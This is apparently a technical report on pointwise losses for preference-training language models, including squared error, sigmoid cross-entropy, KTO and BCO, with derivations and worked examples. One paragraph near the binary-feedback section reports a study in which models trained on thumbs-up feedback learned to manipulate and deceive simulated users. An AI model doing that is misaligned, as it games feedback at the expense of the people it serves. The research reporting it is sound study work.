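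These numbers are more plausible than they look, at least for a single response, because small changes to the token probabilities compound over its length. A factor of 22,000 means making each token about 28% more likely on average in a 40-token summary, or about 5% more likely in a 200-token answer. A policy may not be able to do this for every response in the list at once.

Dividing by 0.05 also magnifies errors in the labels. The choice of opponents alone can give a label a standard error of about 0.08, as in the earlier example with seven opponents. After the division, this becomes 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, so a typical error changes the target ratio by a factor of about five.

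### β and the scale of the labels

In the KL-penalised objective, $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference policy. In point-mse it is closer to a unit conversion. Writing $\ell_k$ for the plain log-ratio $\log(\pi(y_k|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k|x))$, the loss becomes

$$L = \sum_k (\psi_k - \beta \ell_k)^2 = \beta^2 \sum_k \left(\frac{\psi_k}{\beta} - \ell_k\right)^2$$

The factor $\beta^2$ in front doesn't change where the minimum is. $\beta$ affects the solution only by setting the targets for $\ell_k$ at $\psi_k/\beta$, so training with $\beta = 0.05$ has the same solution as training with $\beta = 1$ on labels 20 times as large. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the same equivalence to rewrite the self-play method of Wu and colleagues, who multiply the win rate by $\eta$ instead of multiplying the log-ratio by $\beta = 1/\eta$,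 as others do.

Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles the change needed in each log-ratio. The gradient with respect to $\ell_k$ is $-2\beta(\psi_k - \beta\ell_k)$, which starts at $-2\beta\psi_k$, so halving $\beta$ also halves the initial gradient. Under plain gradient descent on the log-ratios, each step closes a fraction of the remaining gap proportional to $\beta^2$, so halving $\beta$ cuts that fraction to a quarter. Liu and colleagues used Adafactor, an optimiser that divides gradients by a running estimate of their size. This should cancel most of the slowdown, but each log-ratio still has to change twice as much. They also kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to their reward-ranking model, which may not be the one that fits the labels best.

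Because $\beta$ converts units, a value of $\beta$ only makes sense for a particular scale of labels. Multiplying the reward by some factor requires multiplying $\beta$ by the same factor, a rule that Matrenok and colleagues give for the KL-penalised objective and that also applies here. A developer who replaced win rates with ratings out of 10 and left $\beta$ at 0.05 would be training towards a ratio of $e^{100}$, roughly $10^{43}$, for a response rated 5.

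Smaller changes of convention also matter. If a response's match against itself doesn't count, D's label drops from 0.275 to 0.2, and its target ratio at $\beta = 0.05$ falls from 245 to 55. A's target ratio rises from 2.0 million to 8.9 million. The order of the responses doesn't change.

### Moving the zero point

Adding a constant to every label changes the solution in a way that no choice of $\beta$ can undo. At $\beta = 0.05$, adding 0.1 multiplies every target ratio by $e^{2}$, about 7.4. A Bradley–Terry model is unaffected by such a shift, which *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses in a proof. But in point-mse, the zero point of the labels determines which responses should become more likely and which less likely.

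Subtracting 1/2 from each label changes the targets for A, B, C and D to 0.225, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.225. Their order and the gaps between them stay the same, but now A and B should gain probability, while C and D should lose it. At $\beta = 0.05$, the target ratios are 90, 2.7, 0.37 and 0.011. The untrained policy's loss drops from 1.106 to 0.106, so about nine tenths of the original loss came from where the labels were centred rather than from which response was better.

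Wu and colleagues in effect subtract this half. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Kimi's developers trained the models with a squared-error loss whose rewards are shifted by an estimated baseline.

Another option is to use labels centred on zero from the start. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) averages the log-odds of winning, $\log(\Psi_{ki}/(1-\Psi_{ki}))$, whereas LiPO averages the probabilities. Even odds give zero, and swapping the two responses flips the sign, so the labels in a list sum to zero. For the running example, the labels would be 1.11, 0.24, −0.24 and −1.11. The loss still fits each log-ratio to a fixed number by squared error, but it pushes two of the four responses down from the first step.

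### A bounded label and an unbounded score

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, but a log-ratio score can be any negative number. Scores have an upper limit because no probability exceeds one, but for a response of 100 tokens that each had probability one half, that limit is about 3.5 at $\beta = 0.05$, far above any label. Fitting an unbounded output by squared error is normal for quantities such as prices. When the target is a probability, Berzal explains, models usually pass the output through a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1.

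Point-mse leaves out that step, so the negative half of the scale goes unused. Developers cannot mark a response as one that should become less likely, because the lowest possible label, 0, means that the response should stay as likely as it was.

A second consequence is that the scores don't have the same meaning as in DPO, where the difference between two scores is the log-odds that one response beats the other. If training with point-mse succeeds perfectly, A's score is 0.725 and D's is 0.275. The difference of 0.45 corresponds to a 61% chance that A beats D, but the probability in the win matrix is 90%, which would need a difference of 2.2. So scores that match the win rates exactly still fit the pairwise comparisons poorly, because they are too close together as well as too high. Scaling up the labels would spread the scores out, but it would also make them even higher if the labels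 stayed positive.

### Computing the loss

The code for point-mse is short. This version, in Python-like pseudocode, handles one prompt:

```python
def log_prob(model, x, y):
    total = 0
    for t in range(len(y)):                  # response tokens only
        p = model.next_token_probs(x, y[:t])
        total += log(p[y[t]])
    return total                             # a sum, not an average

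def point_mse(policy, reference, x, responses, psi, beta=0.05):
    loss = 0
    for y_k, psi_k in zip(responses, psi):
        ref = stop_gradient(log_prob(reference, x, y_k))
        s_k = beta * (log_prob(policy, x, y_k) - ref)
        loss += (psi_k - s_k) ** 2
    return loss
```

A real implementation computes all of a response's token probabilities in one pass through the network and ignores the padding that makes responses in a batch equally long. Since the reference policy never changes, developers can also compute its log-probabilities once and store them.

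Summing the log-probabilities over tokens is essential. Some training code averages them to avoid favouring short responses, but then a label of 0.5 at $\beta = 0.05$ would require each token's probability to rise by a factor of $e^{10}$. An easy check on the code is that the loss before the first update should equal the sum of the squared labels, which is 1.106 for the running example.

Liu and colleagues computed their losses with Rax, an open-source library of ranking losses. Its documentation, *Ranking Losses*, defines the squared-error loss as a sum, but the function returns a mean by default, so the same check would give 0.277. According to the documentation, the sigmoid loss clips labels to between 0 and 1, but no clipping is mentioned for the squared-error loss. Labels shifted below zero should therefore work with the squared-error loss, but the sigmoid loss would silently turn them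 into zeros.

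## Sigmoid cross-entropy on each score

Point-sigmoid, the other pointwise loss that Liu and colleagues tried, turns the score into a probability before comparing it with the win rate. For one prompt it is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\psi_k\log\sigma(s_k) + (1-\psi_k)\log\big(1-\sigma(s_k)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

This is the same sigmoid as in the Bradley–Terry formula, but it acts on one response's score instead of the difference between two.

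### Each response as a biased coin

Comparing response $k$ with an opponent drawn at random from its list is a Bernoulli trial that response $k$ wins with probability $\psi_k$. The policy's prediction of that probability is $\sigma(s_k)$.

The usual loss for such a prediction is the negative log-probability of the outcome, which is $-\log\sigma(s_k)$ after a win and $-\log(1-\sigma(s_k))$ after a loss. Averaging over many comparisons weights the first term by $\psi_k$ and the second by $1-\psi_k$, which gives the point-sigmoid loss. Training on the win rate therefore has the same average gradient as training on individual votes, with less noise.

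Since $\log\sigma(s) = s - \log(1+e^{s})$ and $\log(1-\sigma(s)) = -\log(1+e^{s})$, each response's term simplifies, and its derivative follows at once:

$$L_k = \log\left(1+e^{s_k}\right) - \psi_k s_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \sigma(s_k) - \psi_k$$

The derivative is zero when the predicted probability equals the label, $\sigma(s_k)=\psi_k$. Solving for the score gives

$$s_k = \log\frac{\psi_k}{1-\psi_k}$$

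This is the log-odds, or logit, of the label. The second derivative, $\sigma(s_k)(1-\sigma(s_k))$, is always positive, so the loss has no other minimum. For A, B, C and D in the running example, with labels of 0.725, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.275, the target scores are 0.97, 0.20, −0.20 and −0.97.

Unlike squared error, this loss stays above zero even when the fit is perfect, because an outcome can be uncertain even when its probability is known. In the example the loss starts at $4\log 2 = 2.773$ and can't go below 2.553, so a perfect fit lowers it by only 8%. A nearly flat training curve is therefore not a sign of failure. Subtracting the minimum, which depends only on the labels, makes progress easier to see.

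In the earlier code, only the line that adds to the loss needs to change:

```python
loss += log(1 + exp(s_k)) - psi_k * s_k
```

Real code would use a softplus function for the first term because `exp` overflows for large scores. Before the first update, the loss should equal $K\log 2$ whatever the labels are.

### The first step of training

At the start, every score is zero and every predicted probability is 1/2, so the gradient is $0.5-\psi_k$. For A, B, C and D, that is −0.225, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.225. The loss therefore raises the scores of A and B and lowers those of C and D, whereas squared error on the same labels raises all four. The initial gradients sum to zero for any list of win rates, because the labels average 1/2.

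Near-ties have almost no effect on the first update. For a list with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the first gradients are −0.01, 0 and 0.01, while squared error would give about −1 for each.

In terms of the network's parameters, the first step is in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\psi_k-\tfrac12\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_k|x)$$

This is close to the first step of a basic reinforcement learning method that uses the win rate as the reward and subtracts the average reward. The two methods differ after that step, because point-sigmoid keeps fitting the same responses towards fixed scores, while reinforcement learning samples new responses.

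A threshold of 1/2 is also lower than the one the KL-penalised objective would set. That threshold is $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is never below the average reward under the reference policy, and this average is 1/2 if the reward is the win rate against that policy. Suppose that A, B, C and D were the only possible responses and equally likely under the reference policy. At $\beta=0.05$ the threshold would be 0.66, so the optimal policy would make only A more likely, whereas point-sigmoid also makes B more likely.

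### Differences from squared error

For small scores, $\sigma(s)$ is close to $\tfrac12+\tfrac{s}{4}$, and the loss for one response is approximately

$$\tfrac18\left(s_k - 4\left(\psi_k-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

So in the middle of the range, point-sigmoid is nearly the same as squared error with the labels centred on zero and multiplied by four. For the example, this approximation gives targets of 0.9, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.9, close to the exact ones. Most of the practical difference between the two losses comes from this centring and scaling, and the curve of the sigmoid matters only for labels or scores far from the middle.

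| | Squared error | Sigmoid cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Target score | $\psi$ | $\log(\psi/(1-\psi))$ |
| Gradient at the start | $-2\psi$ | $0.5-\psi$ |
| Curvature | 2 everywhere | At most 1/4, near 0 for extreme scores |
| Size of the gradient | Unlimited | Always below 1 |
| Target ratio for A at $\beta=0.05$ | 2.0 million | 263 million |
| Target ratio for B | 59,874 | 55 |
| Target ratio for C | 8,103 | 0.018 |
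| Target ratio for D | 245 | $3.8\times10^{-9}$ |

The low curvature keeps the gradients of point-sigmoid small, so it corrects mistakes slowly. If A's score overshoots to 5, squared error has a gradient of 8.55, while point-sigmoid has a gradient of only 0.27. The point-sigmoid gradient is the difference between the predicted probability, 0.993, and the target, 0.725, so it is small even though the score is far from its optimum of 0.97.

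Labels near 0 and 1 have extreme targets. In a list of eight, a response certain to beat the other seven has a label of 0.9375 and a target score of $\log 15 = 2.71$. At $\beta=0.05$ that means a ratio of $15^{20}$, about $3\times10^{23}$. Without the response's match against itself, the label would be 1 and the target infinite. The self-match keeps every target finite by adding half a win and one match, a standard correction when estimating a probability from few trials.

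Point-sigmoid also amplifies errors in the labels. A small error in $\psi$ moves the target score by about $1/(\psi(1-\psi))$ times as much, which is 4 times at a label of 0.5, 5 times at 0.725 and 17 times at 0.9375. The error of 0.08 that seven random opponents can cause would move A's target score by about 0.40 and change its target ratio at $\beta=0.05$ by a factor of about 3,000, compared with five under squared error. However, the target scores are also further apart under point-sigmoid, so the resulting error is about a fifth of the gap between A's and D's targets under both losses. Label errors are therefore about equally likely to change the order of the responses under either loss, except near the ends of the scale, but they make the probabilities much less certain under point-sigmoid.

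### Why the targets aren't Bradley–Terry strengths

Point-sigmoid does not recover the strengths of the Bradley–Terry model, even when the preferences follow that model exactly. One might expect it to, because its scores are logits and score differences in the Bradley–Terry model are log-odds.

Suppose people prefer the first of two responses with probability 0.9. Without self-matches, the labels are 0.9 and 0.1, and point-sigmoid sets the scores to 2.20 and −2.20, a difference of 4.39. Under Bradley–Terry, that difference implies a preference of 98.8%. The correct difference is $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$. Each label already contains the whole comparison, so the difference counts it twice. With self-matches, the labels are 0.7 and 0.3, the difference is 1.69, and the implied preference is 84%, which is too low.

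DPO gets this case right if it trains on votes in the true proportions. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if a share $\alpha$ of people prefers $y_w$, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

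Point-sigmoid without self-matches would have an exponent of $2/\beta$ instead.

Longer lists don't fix the problem. Suppose three responses have strengths of 2, 0 and −2. The first beats the second with probability 0.881 and the third with probability 0.982, so its label, which averages these with the 0.5 from its self-match, is 0.788. The logits of the three labels, which are the target scores, are 1.31, 0 and −1.31. These scores are too close together, and they would change if the list had other opponents, though the strengths would not.

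The problem is that point-sigmoid averages the probabilities before taking the logit. Taking the logit of each probability first gives the differences in strength, which for the strongest response are 0, 2 and 4, with an average of exactly 2. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a general objective that averages an increasing function of the win probabilities and subtracts a KL penalty. If the function is the logit and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the optimum is the same as DPO's. The labels of Zhang and colleagues also average log-odds. However, a single comparison with a probability near 1 can dominate such an average.

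This matters less when the scores are used only to rank responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model often needs only the right order, for instance to pick the best of several sampled responses, and that a simple classifier can provide it without calibrated probabilities. The logit preserves the order of the win rates, so point-sigmoid's targets would be sufficient for that purpose. For a policy, the sizes of the scores also matter, because they determine how often it produces each response.

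### Labels of 0 and 1

Many developers have only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. For a response with score $s$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(s)$ if the label is 1 (thumbs-up) and $-\log(1-\sigma(s))$, which equals $-\log\sigma(-s)$, if the label is 0 (thumbs-down). Both losses can approach zero, but no finite score reaches it. The gradient for a thumbs-up, $\sigma(s)-1$, is always negative, so gradient descent keeps raising the score, though by smaller amounts as the score grows.

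If many users vote on the same response, the score that minimizes the loss is the log-odds of a thumbs-up. With 70% thumbs-up, that score is $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. But each response usually has only one vote, so a large network can fit each vote individually and push the scores towards large positive or negative values.

The same problem affects pairwise losses that treat every preference as certain. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) replaced the certain label with a soft one, a probability calculated from the difference between the two responses' ratings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on preferences from Reddit, using net votes as ratings, and tested it on MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10. The model scored 6.84 before preference training, 6.49 after training with DPO's hard labels, and 7.23 with soft labels. On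 a second dataset, with ratings from GPT-4, the gain over hard labels was small, from 7.40 to 7.53. These results are for pairs, but the same reasoning applies to single responses, whose win rates are already probabilities.

Methods for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data appeared at about the same time as LiPO. An early one, Pointwise DPO, from late 2023, applied DPO's log-ratio reward to binary and continuous labels on single responses. A companion method, ULMA, combined Pointwise DPO with supervised fine-tuning in one step. Two methods from 2024 kept the log-ratio score but subtracted a reference point from it.

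### Subtracting a reference point from cross-entropy

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, started from the plain loss and asked how it relates to DPO. Suppose that $y_w$ has a thumbs-up and $y_l$ a thumbs-down for the same prompt. They prove that

$$-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l) < -\log\sigma(s_w) - \log\sigma(-s_l)$$

For any $a$ and $b$, the product $(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})$ equals $1+e^{-(a+b)}$ plus the positive terms $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$. Setting $a=s_w$ and $b=-s_l$ and taking logarithms proves the inequality. The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is cross-entropy with labels of 1 and 0, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

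The cross-entropy upper bound can be far above the DPO loss. If $s_w=3$ and $s_l=2$, the scores rank the responses correctly and the DPO loss is 0.31, but the cross-entropy is 2.18, nearly all of it because the rejected response has a positive score. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a shift $\delta$ from both scores. Their formula gives the average of the two scores, 2.5, as the best shift for this pair, which lowers the cross-entropy to 0.95. For unpaired data, they use the midpoint between the average scores of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, tracked with a moving average.

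They tested the shift on two preference datasets with models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. Plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO. Adding the shift improved the results for both models on both datasets and beat DPO in two of the four cases. Because every prompt in these datasets had both a chosen and a rejected response, the improvement couldn't have come from differences between the prompts.

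In real feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data often contain different kinds of prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up will be on writing prompts and most thumbs-down on coding prompts, and the model may learn to avoid code. The full method, BCO, weights each thumbs-down example by the ratio of its prompt's probability in the thumbs-up data to its probability in the thumbs-down data. A small classifier estimates this ratio from the prompt's text.

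### KTO and the missing logarithm

The best-known method for binary labels is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, KTO, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In the notation used here, and with equal weights on good and bad responses, the loss of Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, is

$$1-\sigma(s-\beta z_0)\ \text{ for a thumbs-up}, \qquad \sigma(s-\beta z_0)\ \text{ for a thumbs-down}$$

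The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. If the policy raises the scores of good and bad text alike, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve. Sampling from the policy to measure the divergence would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They don't pass gradients through the result.

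KTO's $z_0$ can't be negative, whereas BCO's $\delta$ can fall with the scores if both kinds of response become less likely. Neither is specific to the prompt, so neither can replace $\beta\log Z(x)$. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) presents NCA, a loss that weights the two sigmoid terms so that this constant appears in its optimum.

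*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies KTO to a simple yes-or-no classifier, where the effect of the reference point $z_0$ is exactly computable. If the classifier gives "yes" a probability of $p$ and the reference model gives it 1/2, then subtracting $z_0$ from the log-ratio leaves $(1-p)\log(p/(1-p))$. At $p=0.9$ this is 0.22, although the log-odds are 2.20, so growing confidence brings little reward.

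KTO also differs from cross-entropy in having no logarithm. Its loss is the absolute difference between the label and the predicted probability, so it fits the median vote instead of the average. With a fixed reference point, KTO therefore pushes the predicted probability toward 1 for a response with 70% approval, just as it does for one with 100%, while cross-entropy is minimized at 0.7. This makes KTO a poor choice for fitting win rates, which are useful because they are fractions. For ratings, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using a threshold to separate good from bad and giving extreme ratings more weight.

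KTO's absolute error is useful when labels are wrong. A thumbs-up response that scores 5 below the reference point has a gradient of −0.99 under cross-entropy but −0.007 under KTO, so it has almost no effect on KTO training. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such examples are often mislabelled. They acknowledge that some are correct but hard to learn, in which case KTO may underfit.

In one experiment, they compared the two shapes directly. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences from GPT-4. They treated the preferred response in each pair as good and the other as bad.

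| Loss | School maths (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with $\log\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The third row is essentially sigmoid cross-entropy with 0/1 labels and a reference point. It did about as well as DPO and much worse than KTO, but on two other benchmarks, of general knowledge and programming, it scored nearly the same as KTO. The 0/1 labels probably helped KTO. They mark the losing response as bad even when it is nearly as good as the winner, and this does less harm to a loss like KTO's, which gives little weight to contradictory examples. With win rates as labels, both responses would get about 1/2.

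### Binary feedback since 2025

Most later methods build on KTO. *Step-KTO* (2025) extends it from final answers to the individual steps of mathematical solutions, *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to models that don't write one token at a time, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it to train models to write code. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) adapts binary signals to individual users. It subtracts a "positive bias" from the negative examples, so the model learns what is particular to a user without becoming less helpful in general.

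Other work examines the feedback itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained repeatedly with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users learned to manipulate those users. The paper attributes this to the imperfect feedback and predicts the same result with other training methods. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats cross-entropy on each response's true preference as the ideal loss for a reward model, but notes that developers see only signals such as copying, liking or sharing. A user may be satisfied with an answer without clicking anything, so labeling responses without clicks as 0 would teach the model that many good answers are bad.

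## Why a language model cannot meet these targets

Point-mse and point-sigmoid give each response its own target score, but the policy can't set each score separately. Its probabilities for a prompt must sum to one, so making some responses more likely makes the rest less likely. The policy therefore can't meet either loss's targets across all the responses the reference policy might produce.

### The constraint on the scores

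Dividing a log-ratio score by $\beta$ and taking the exponential gives back the ratio of probabilities, $\exp(s/\beta) = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The average of this ratio over responses drawn from the reference policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_y \pi(y|x) = 1$$

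The toy case with three responses gives a check. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy multiplied their probabilities by 0.36, 0.97 and 2.64. These ratios average 1 when weighted by the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Chen and colleagues state the same condition for $\beta = 1$ and call scores that meet it self-normalised. No loss can make a language model violate this condition. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that the softmax function producing the model's output always gives probabilities that sum to one, so the condition holds throughout training. If the targets violate the condition, the policy cannot match them.

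The average of the scores themselves follows from the definition of the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[s(x,y)\right] = \beta\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\right)$$

This is zero if the policy hasn't changed and negative otherwise, because a logarithm falls more when a probability decreases than it rises when the probability increases by the same amount. If two responses start at 50% each and training moves them to 80% and 20%, their log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. The divergence here has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the training objective.

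*From r to Q* (2024) uses this identity to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first. Those responses are then roughly a sample from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so their average score has to fall below zero as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, the scores of both preferred and rejected summaries fell after such fine-tuning, although the gap between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the preferred summaries' scores stayed above zero.

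Win-rate labels average $+\tfrac12$, but the scores that point-mse fits to them can't average more than zero, so the labels exceed the scores by at least $\tfrac12$ on average. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so the expected squared error per response is at least $\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac14$ for any policy.

The positive and negative targets of point-sigmoid roughly cancel, but they could average zero only if the policy hadn't changed at all. The exponential also gives far more weight to the positive scores. For typical samples, the target ratios would have to average 1. In the four-response example at $\beta = 0.05$, they average about 513,000 under squared error and 66 million under sigmoid cross-entropy.

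### Why a short list can still be fitted

A policy can still fit one list of long responses exactly. A 100-token response can easily have a probability of $10^{-30}$. Multiplying that by 2 million, A's target ratio under squared error, gives $2\times10^{-24}$, which is still negligible. The total probability of the other possible responses has to fall by only that amount.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) treats all the unlabelled responses as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. If A, B, C and D all start at a probability of $10^{-30}$ and reach their squared-error targets, the hyper response's score drops from 0 to about $-10^{-25}$, a change too small to detect in any training run.

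The policy cannot meet all the targets when the responses to be fitted make up a noticeable share of what the reference policy produces, because their probabilities would have to sum to more than 1. If labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average target ratio under squared error at $\beta = 0.05$ is $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, about 24 million. The policy can therefore meet the targets only for responses that together hold at most one part in 24 million of the reference policy's probability. If each response has a reference probability of $10^{-30}$, that still allows more than $10^{22}$ responses, far more than any dataset contains.

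Short answers quickly reach the limit on scores. A response with reference probability $p$ can't score above $-\beta\log p$, because its probability can't exceed one. For a one-word answer with a reference probability of 30%, the highest possible score at $\beta=0.05$ is 0.06. Under squared error, that score can't reach even 0.0625, the label of a response that loses every comparison in a list of eight.

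For long responses, the conflict appears in generalisation. The training responses are a random or nearly random sample from the reference policy, so another eight samples for the same prompt will be much like them. A network that has learned to score typical answers at about 0.5 would have to score new ones similarly, but the average score across new samples can't be above zero. The policy can get around this only by memorising the training set, raising the probability of those exact texts and very slightly lowering the probability of everything that resembles them. This would be useless even if it worked, and it is hard to do for many prompts at once because the network uses the same parameters for all texts.

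Im and colleagues give a toy example in which probability moves from labelled responses to an unlabelled one. A reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the training data contain only a preference for B over A. If DPO lowers the probabilities of both A and B, the probability of C rises, although nobody has judged C. Positive targets have the opposite effect, raising the probability of labelled responses and lowering that of unlabelled ones, some of which may be better.

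### The best policy under squared error

If no policy can fit the targets exactly across the whole distribution, the next step is to find the policy that comes closest. The calculation in this and the next two subsections is original to this report. It describes what each loss would produce with unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, assuming that the responses are sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, their labels are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is small.

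Write $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the ratio of a response's probabilities, so that $s = \beta\log w$ and the constraint is that $w$ averages 1. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ adds the constraint to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\psi-\beta\log w)^2\right] + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]-1\right)$$

Each response has its own $w$, so the derivative for each one must be zero:

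$$-\frac{2\beta(\psi - s)}{w} + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = c\,(\psi - s), \qquad c = \frac{2\beta}{\lambda}$$

The factor $c$ is the same for every response, and the constraint determines it. Averaging both sides gives $1 = c\,(\tfrac12 - \mathbb{E}[s])$. When $\beta$ is small, $s=\beta\log w$ is small compared with nearly all the labels, so $c$ is close to 2 and

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \approx 2\psi$$

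So the exponential targets become a mild, linear reweighting. The best response becomes twice as likely instead of 485 million times as likely. The average label of the policy's responses is $\int_0^1 \psi\cdot 2\psi\, d\psi = \tfrac23$, compared with $\tfrac12$ before training. Solving the equations numerically at $\beta = 0.05$ gives $c = 1.97$ and an average label of 0.65, so the approximation is good. It is worst for the lowest labels, where a response with a label of 0 keeps about 17% of its original probability rather than none.

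We can produce this policy without any training by sampling two responses from the reference policy and keeping the one the judge prefers. A response then appears with probability $2\psi\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whatever the distribution of the labels, so point-mse can at best match this procedure.

The result also has a counterpart in reward-weighted regression, a reinforcement learning method in which the new policy is the old one with each action weighted by its expected return (*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, 2021). With $\psi$ as the return, the new policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\psi$ divided by the average label of $\tfrac12$, which is again $2\psi\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$. According to *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026), this update is equivalent to imitating only the successful attempts, and repeating it leads to an optimal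 policy if all rewards are positive. Point-mse with fixed data performs this update only once.

Real win rates cluster closer to 1/2 than uniform labels, so the gain is smaller. Under $w = 2\psi$, the average label is $\tfrac12 + 2\,\text{Var}(\psi)$. A standard deviation of 0.29, as for uniform labels, gives the $\tfrac23$ above, and one of 0.16, as in the four-response example, gives 0.55.

### The best policy under sigmoid cross-entropy

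The same steps work for point-sigmoid. The derivative of its loss with respect to $s$ is $\sigma(s)-\psi$, and the derivative of $s$ with respect to $w$ is $\beta/w$, so

$$w = c\,\big(\psi - \sigma(s)\big), \qquad c = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}$$

Ratios of probabilities are positive, so $\sigma(s)$ must be below $\psi$ for every response. If the label is above 1/2, the score can stay near zero, where $\sigma(s)\approx\tfrac12$ and the ratio is about $c\,(\psi-\tfrac12)$. If the label is below 1/2, the score must be clearly negative, and dividing it by a small $\beta$ gives a log-ratio so negative that the response keeps very little of its original probability. At $\beta = 0.05$, a label of 0.4 leaves a response with about 0.03% of its original probability.

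Only the upper half of the labels then contributes to the average ratio. The integral of $\psi-\tfrac12$ from $\tfrac12$ to 1 is $\tfrac18$, so $c \approx 8$ and

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \approx \begin{cases} 8\left(\psi-\tfrac12\right) & \psi > \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \psi < \tfrac12\end{cases} \qquad\quad \int_{1/2}^1 \psi\cdot 8\left(\psi-\tfrac12\right)d\psi = \tfrac56$$

The average label is about $\tfrac56$, the same as for the best of five samples. The numerical solution at $\beta=0.05$ is 0.83.

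Sigmoid cross-entropy improves on squared error because of its zero point, not the sigmoid. Squared error on labels with 1/2 subtracted gives the condition $w = c\,(\psi-\tfrac12-s)$, which leads to the same policy as sigmoid cross-entropy when $\beta$ is small.

### Comparison with the KL-penalised optimum

With $\psi$ as the reward in the objective introduced at the start, the optimal policy has $w = \exp(\psi/\beta)/Z$. Matrenok and colleagues derive $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ for uniform labels. The average label of this policy is almost exactly $1-\beta$, or 0.95 at $\beta=0.05$. Matrenok and colleagues also interpret the policy as an approximation to keeping the best of $1/\beta+1$ samples, or 21 at this $\beta$.

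| At $\beta=0.05$, uniform labels | Squared error | Sigmoid cross-entropy | KL-penalised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 1.9 | 3.9 | 20 |
| Responses that gain probability | Top 49% | Top 38% | Top 15% |
| Average label | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Average label minus KL penalty | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The two plain losses stay closer to the reference policy, but the last row shows that this doesn't make up for their lower rewards, because the KL penalty is too small at this $\beta$.

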